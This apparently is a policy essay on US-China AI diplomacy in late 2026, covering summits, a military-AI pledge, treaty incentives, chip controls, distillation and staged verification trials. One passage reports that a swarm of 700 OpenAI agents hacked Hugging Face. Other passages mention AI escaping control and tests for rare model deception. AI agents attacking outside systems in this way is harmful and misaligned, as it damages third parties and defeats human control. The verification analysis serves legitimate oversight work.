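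The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a fuller Chinese account, adds that Trump named superintelligence, energy and farm goods as areas for more cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Neither account describes a session of the AI dialogue that the two governments had promised for November.

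The report of a military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it would let a machine choose small targets by itself. The two Chinese accounts do not mention military AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would considerably extend that commitment if Beijing shares it.

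Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to verify. A signed log could show that an officer approved each strike, but an officer approving 1,000 strikes in a day would have less than 90 seconds for each. No army would show a rival such a log during a war. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese accounts or in Bessent's reported remarks.

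### How much to promise

Sheehan's July 2026 proposal is the least demanding. He wants the two countries to work on safety in parallel and share some methods, without a binding deal. The best reason for this is that each government already wants to stop its own AI from helping terrorists or escaping control. Each gains from better tests even if its rival ignores them, so neither needs proof that the other complies. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which is close to Sheehan's idea.

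Parallel work is weakest where safety requires delay. A government might readily copy a rival's test, but it would be less willing to hold back a model for six months while the rival kept training.

MIRI wants a verified treaty because it expects sufficiently advanced AI to cause human extinction whoever builds it. If that is right, being ahead protects nobody. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts the premise, but a government that doubts it would see large and certain losses from the treaty. The draft treaty's low limit on training compute would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could exceed it with a small amount of unmonitored hardware.

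Shih, Song and colleagues, a group with American and Chinese members, published their paper five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They want the two countries to develop verification methods that both trust before settling on an arrangement. Governments that wait for a crisis will not have the two decades that seismologists had to prepare for the nuclear test ban. Research can also go ahead while politicians disagree about its use. But everyone who helps design a check learns how to defeat it, and governments could fund the research to avoid making a decision.

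The heads of the AI laboratories have a more immediate problem, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. In July 2026, leading figures at the laboratories requested tools for pacing development, which would make a joint slowdown possible without committing anyone to one. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned, in a statement Lim and Kok quote, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A slowdown on those terms depends on China slowing down too, and on someone being able to check that it has. Governments should not let the laboratories set the pace themselves, because a limit that suits today's leaders may also keep out new competitors.

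Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. On that view, a pause that froze the present order would be a way to keep China second. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful about the incident channel, because it requires only that both sides admit they share certain weaknesses, not that they trust each other first. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last.

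Sceptics doubt that any of this will restrain the competition. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the channel is easy to achieve but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively, and he expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Other sceptics assume that a rival would sign an agreement and cheat. Some American officials see little reason to accept limits at all. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

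### Why the leader might refuse even a perfect check

A simple model shows how much better verification could do to change such minds. Suppose the leading state expects to win the race with probability *p*. Winning is worth *G*, and losing costs *G*. With probability *q*, the race ends in a catastrophe instead, which costs *D*. Under an agreement the two sides stay level, which is worth nothing to either, unless the rival cheats unnoticed and wins. The chance of that is *c*. The leader does better by signing if

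$$\frac{D}{G} > \frac{(1-q)(2p-1)+c}{q}$$

The left-hand side is how many times worse a catastrophe would be than simply losing the race. With *q* at 5%, an invented figure, the leader signs only if that ratio is above:

| Leader's chance of winning | Perfect verification (*c* = 0) | 5% chance of unnoticed cheating | 30% chance of unnoticed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
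| 90% | 15.2 | 16.2 | 21.2 |

Going from poor to perfect verification lowers the required ratio by 6 in every row. Confidence matters more, since a leader who is 90% sure of winning needs a ratio about 15 higher than one who sees even odds. Better verification can therefore persuade a leader who is nearly convinced already, but probably not one who expects to win easily. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, and an official who believes that will assign a high *p*.

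The bar also depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. If the leader raised its estimate, *q*, from 5% to 10%, the bar in the middle of the table would fall from 8.6 to 4.1. Honest incident reports could therefore help an agreement as much as better instruments, if they convinced the leader that the race was more dangerous than it had thought.

A state that is behind has much more to gain from an agreement that leaves the two sides level. With a 30% chance of winning the race, it would sign even if the leader had a 30% chance of cheating unnoticed. But in practice an agreement might preserve the leader's advantage, and then the state that is behind could do better by racing. This is roughly Beijing's objection to a slowdown.

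### Chips and copied answers

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remains the most advanced China can buy under licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own.

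Unlike an agreement, export controls do not depend on China keeping its word. But they can make later verification harder by pushing Chinese companies from rented foreign chips, which leave records with a cloud company, to Huawei chips at home. They also weaken the American bargaining position in one respect, because Beijing can ask why it should accept limits on its models when Washington already limits its chips. Negotiators could link the two issues by offering licences for chips that stay in monitored data centres. The United States would then have to decide how much extra Chinese computing power to accept in return for being able to monitor it.

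The dispute over distillation is more bitter. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

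Distillation is common in the industry and is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The difference matters because a government that attributes its rival's progress to copying will expect to restore its lead by stopping the copying.

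The dispute also affects which tests are acceptable. A foreign evaluator who questions a model through an interface does the same thing as a distiller, and the developer might not be able to tell them apart from its logs. State B's 500 questions in the hypothetical test would yield about 100,000 tokens of answers, far too few to copy a model's general abilities. But a thorough search for rare deception might need 30,000 long tasks, and a competitor could learn a good deal from those transcripts. American companies would therefore have reason to prefer tests that give the rival only the score, either by running in a sealed enclave or by using a zero-knowledge proof.

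Distillation also weakens limits on training compute. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can reach a given ability with fewer operations. A Chinese laboratory could truthfully declare a small training run and still produce a model that the limit was supposed to prevent. An agreement would have to cover where training data came from, and disclosing that would reveal much more than a count of operations.

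### Spies, companies and Congress

Visiting inspectors would face at least as much suspicion as they did in the arms-control cases, where access that revealed cheating also revealed other secrets. Spying allegations involving Nvidia were in the news when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the allegations a smear, and Bessent said they did not come up in the meeting. Given this suspicion, a politician who invited Chinese engineers into an American data centre would take a personal risk, and a Chinese official who admitted Americans would probably take a greater one.

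Governments also cannot disclose what their companies have not told them. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide share open AI models. Even if the incident channel had existed then, Washington could not have warned Beijing until it learned of the attack. A company in that position has to consider legal advice, its customers and its competitors before it calls a government. Harjani considers the lack of private-sector involvement a key gap in the plan. The new auditors under the White House Accord do not fill that gap because they report to company boards.

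Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the publication Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A new law could require companies to report incidents to the government quickly, which would make the channel with China more useful. Congress could also pay for trials of verification equipment.

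A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, and therefore support from both parties. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily, so Beijing may reasonably wonder how long any American promise would last. People who support regulating AI at home do not necessarily support trusting China, and the outgoing Congress was already close to passing tighter controls on chips.

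### What could come first

The easiest steps to start are those that reveal least. They also provide the least evidence about a rival's secret models.

| Step | What each side reveals | Who could start it | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods | How it tests, and hints about what it fears | CAISI and a Chinese state-backed institute | Both get similar scores for the same public model |
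| Notify incidents | Failures of its own systems | The two governments, with reports from companies | Quick answers, and reports of incidents the rival already knew about |
| Joint trial on an old or open model | How it attacks and defends equipment | Universities and engineering firms, with government permission | The checks catch planted cheating and protect planted secrets |
| Checks on live systems | Where selected models run, and how heavily | The two governments, with the companies' consent | Faults get an agreed explanation, and checks continue during a crisis |

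**Test methods.** The two institutes can exchange procedures without sharing their dangerous questions. Each could explain how many attempts it gives a model, which tools it allows, how it removes refusals and how it marks answers. They could then compare scores on a public model, since matching scores would prove much more than exchanged documents. If each institute drew its own 500 harmless questions from a common pool and the model's true success rate was 18%, chance alone would usually make their scores differ by no more than about five percentage points.

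**Incidents.** Sun suggests named points of contact, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. All three are necessary because earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two governments should test the channel with unannounced calls, including at night. They also need to agree on how soon to report an incident. A state will want to fix a flaw before describing it to a rival, but if an AI agent is spreading from one country's networks to the other's, a warning after the repair would come too late.

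Reports can also build a record of honesty. Suppose American intelligence independently learns of ten serious incidents in China, and China had already reported eight of them. Officials could estimate that China reports about 80% of its serious incidents. The true share may be lower, since the incidents that spies discover are probably the hardest to conceal. But the estimate would improve with every year of reports, and neither side would have to admit an inspector.

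Engineers from both countries could hold a joint trial in which they attach network taps to one rack of servers, run a model on it and try to defeat each other's equipment. They could use one American and one Chinese model whose weights are already public, so that neither country gave up a secret. With the right licences, equipment like that in Amodo Design's pilot could run in both countries. Singapore would be a plausible site if neither government wanted to host the other's engineers.

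The trial would need a neutral referee and tests that the system could fail. For example, the referee could secretly replace 1% of the model's answers in each of 20 runs. If the mathematics is right, replaying 300 answers per run should catch the substitution in about 19 of the 20 runs. The referee could also hide a random number in the data and offer a prize to any visiting engineer who extracts it. If the system passed, both governments could trust the equipment under those conditions. If it failed, the failure would do them little harm because the model would be public. They would still have to worry about attacks that an intelligence service had held back during the trial.

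Only governments could authorise checks on models in use, and the companies that own the models would have to cooperate. The two countries could sensibly start with one public service each, such as a chatbot, with a record of hashes and a jointly guarded site where both sides replay a random sample of answers. Military and intelligence systems would be excluded. Each side would learn where the other's service ran and roughly how busy it was, but the weights would stay on the owner's premises.

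The agreement would also need rules for when relations worsen. New START inspections never resumed after their pandemic pause, so American and Chinese negotiators should decide in advance which automatic checks continue if visits stop. A dispute over Taiwan would test the arrangement better than several years without a crisis. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could approve an exchange of test methods without either country opening a data centre to inspectors.
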